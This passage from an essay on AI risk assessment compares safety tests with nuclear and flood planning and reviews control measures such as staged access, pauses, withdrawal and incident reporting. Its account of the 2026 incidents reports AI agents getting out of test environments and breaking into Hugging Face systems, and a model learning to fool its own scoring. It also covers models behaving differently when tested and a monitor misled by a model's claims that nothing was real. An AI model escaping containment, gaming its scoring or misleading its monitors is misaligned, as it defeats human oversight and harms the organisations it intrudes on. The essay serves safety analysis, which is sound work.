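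The evidence is mixed on whether some flaws show only outside the assumed conditions. Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not warn it of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. But it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards. OpenAI could have counted its unsolved tasks at any time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Much of what went wrong in 2026 had therefore appeared earlier in a weaker form, as in Texas, where instruments had frozen in previous winters. The claim holds, but developers shouldn't use it to excuse every surprise.

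How limited the evidence from a pass is depends on how many flaws the assessment can reveal. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and that the tests would expose 60% of such flaws. After a pass, the chance of a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

so the pass has halved the risk. If the tests would expose only 10% of the flaws, the chance falls only from 20% to 18%. Both passes look the same from the outside, and nobody knows the real percentage for any current model. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a formality, and a pass of the weaker kind can easily turn into that.

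Limited evidence justifies preparing for unpredicted events only if the possible loss is large and general preparations would cost much less. Without those two assumptions, the same reasoning would count against bridges and medicines, which also pass tests under assumed conditions, and nobody concludes that we should do without them. Drug regulators do make general preparations. They can't list every side effect in advance, so they collect reports and can recall a drug whatever the side effect turns out to be.

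Every preparation relies on some prediction. The portable FLEX pumps and generators, for example, are no help if the flood has reached their store. A sensible conclusion is that a preparation is better the fewer assumptions it depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby make a compatible point when they ask AI safety frameworks to consider recovery, both before and after a situation escalates, as well as the loss itself.

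### Where models differ from tsunamis

Sand left by past tsunamis and weather station records give engineers some data for estimating how often a flood will occur, even if they disagree over whether it comes once in 300 years or once in 1,000. A new AI model has no such history. Its developer can run a hundred thousand trials, which no seismologist can do with an earthquake. But nobody knows how closely those trials resemble real use, so relevant data is still scarce. Any claim that a new model will cause a disaster less than once in 10,000 years would rest almost entirely on judgement.

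Models also change much faster than coasts do. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the share of runs with a severely harmful action was 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5, 12% for Sonnet 5 and 31% for Opus 5, so one model's result was a poor guide to the next.

Small training decisions may matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so the tests could not establish that it was less safe. Staff also found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

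Another difference from natural hazards is that people attack models deliberately. A weakness that appears in one ordinary conversation in a million may seem negligible, but an attacker can search for it, use it repeatedly and tell others. An exceedance probability has little meaning when an attacker chooses the conditions. Security planners in some industries instead define a design basis threat, a description of the attacker that a defence must withstand. This is a better model for misuse of AI than a flood height.

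Unlike the sea, an AI model may also behave better when it is being tested. Developers may be able to correct for this. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a type of label to its computer code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then altered its internal activity while it ran, and it behaved in tests as it did in use. The labels were a harmless stand-in, and the researchers had trained the difference in deliberately, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a difference that arose by accident.

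A model is far easier to study and to stop than a reactor. Anthropic could restart its models from chosen points in the record of an incident, change the evidence they saw and watch what they did. Nobody can rerun the Fukushima Daiichi accident with the switchboards on a higher floor to see what would have changed. A developer can also add filters to a model overnight, or stop running it. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and that heat destroyed the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi even though they had shut down on time.

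But stopping a model does not undo what it has already done to other people's computers, and no one can stop it once its weights are public. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in its incident. Copies of a model are also more alike than generators ever are, so they share the same flaws. If a company uses one copy to check another's work, both can fail together, like backup generators in the same flooded basement.

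The comparison therefore seems to be a sound warning about what passing a safety test can establish, but a poor source of numbers. This makes preparations that need no frequency estimate more valuable for AI than for nuclear plants, if they work.

### What would correspond to FLEX

Four measures come closest to FLEX, because none of them requires a developer to know in advance what will go wrong:

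| Measure | How it helps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Few people and systems meet a new model first | Early stages are at least as well protected as later ones, and problems show up at small scale |
| Pauses | An unexplained problem stops growing | Somebody notices it, has the authority to stop work and accepts the cost |
| Rehearsed withdrawal | The developer can take a model out of use quickly | The developer controls every copy, and customers can manage without it |
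| Incident reporting | Others can look for the same fault | Somebody detects the incident and is willing to publish it |

OpenAI and Anthropic had in effect ordered their stages of access by number of users, assuming that starting with fewer users would provide protection. The events of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, when few people use a model but its safeguards are weakest. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of evaluation, the rate at which a model broke into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. Anthropic's biological filters covered its customers but not its contractors, a much smaller group.

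They have since started to change this. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. Staged access is still useful, because an accident during a few hundred test runs is easier to trace than one among millions of users, but the earliest stage needs the strongest containment.

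Two AI developers have paused training, which was not obviously possible beforehand. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and that Anthropic later paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations until new rules were in place. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it described the cost and delay to its research as significant.

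These pauses were partial and came only after models had reached real organisations, and the companies set their own terms for ending them. Anthropic's earlier stops are better evidence that a pause can help people find problems before they cause harm. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its own scoring. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the exercises for faults. But a pause helps only if people act on the warnings. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms, and Anthropic thinks the faults they missed may have contributed to the incidents.

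Under OpenAI's rule for withdrawal, on-call staff must pause an activity if a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In July, more than a week passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's systems and the day OpenAI linked that access to them. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the access. This estimate probably overstates the monitors' performance, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved them.

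Anthropic tested one of its own monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, with a worse result: it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. The reasoning contained firm claims that nothing was real, and these had misled the monitor. The monitor was therefore exposed to the failure it was meant to catch, like an emergency pump stored within reach of the flood in the earlier calculation.

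Withdrawing a released model from customers is a different task from stopping a test, and neither company's account of its new measures mentions a drill for it. Withdrawal would resemble load shedding, because cutting off a model also cuts off customers such as a hospital that uses it to sort letters. Before an emergency, the developer therefore needs a list of critical customers and something for them to fall back on. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger shutdown without any human decision. That would be faster, but the generator relays in Texas illustrate how an automatic cut-off can make an emergency worse if nobody has worked out what else it disconnects.

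Incident reporting has the best record of the four. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part in it five days later. Anthropic then searched its records and found something similar, which at least two of the three organisations it identified had not noticed. Reporting one company's failure therefore exposed another's, even though nobody had predicted either.

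The reports were less reliable than that sequence suggests. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which went unnoticed until August, and its first explanation did not hold up when the company looked again. OpenAI invited METR and the safety group Redwood Research to examine its case, and Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to staff and records for at least eight weeks. Both arrangements depend on the consent of the company being examined.

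The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism is fair of the systems then in use. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and it identified the first three incidents within two days of starting to look.
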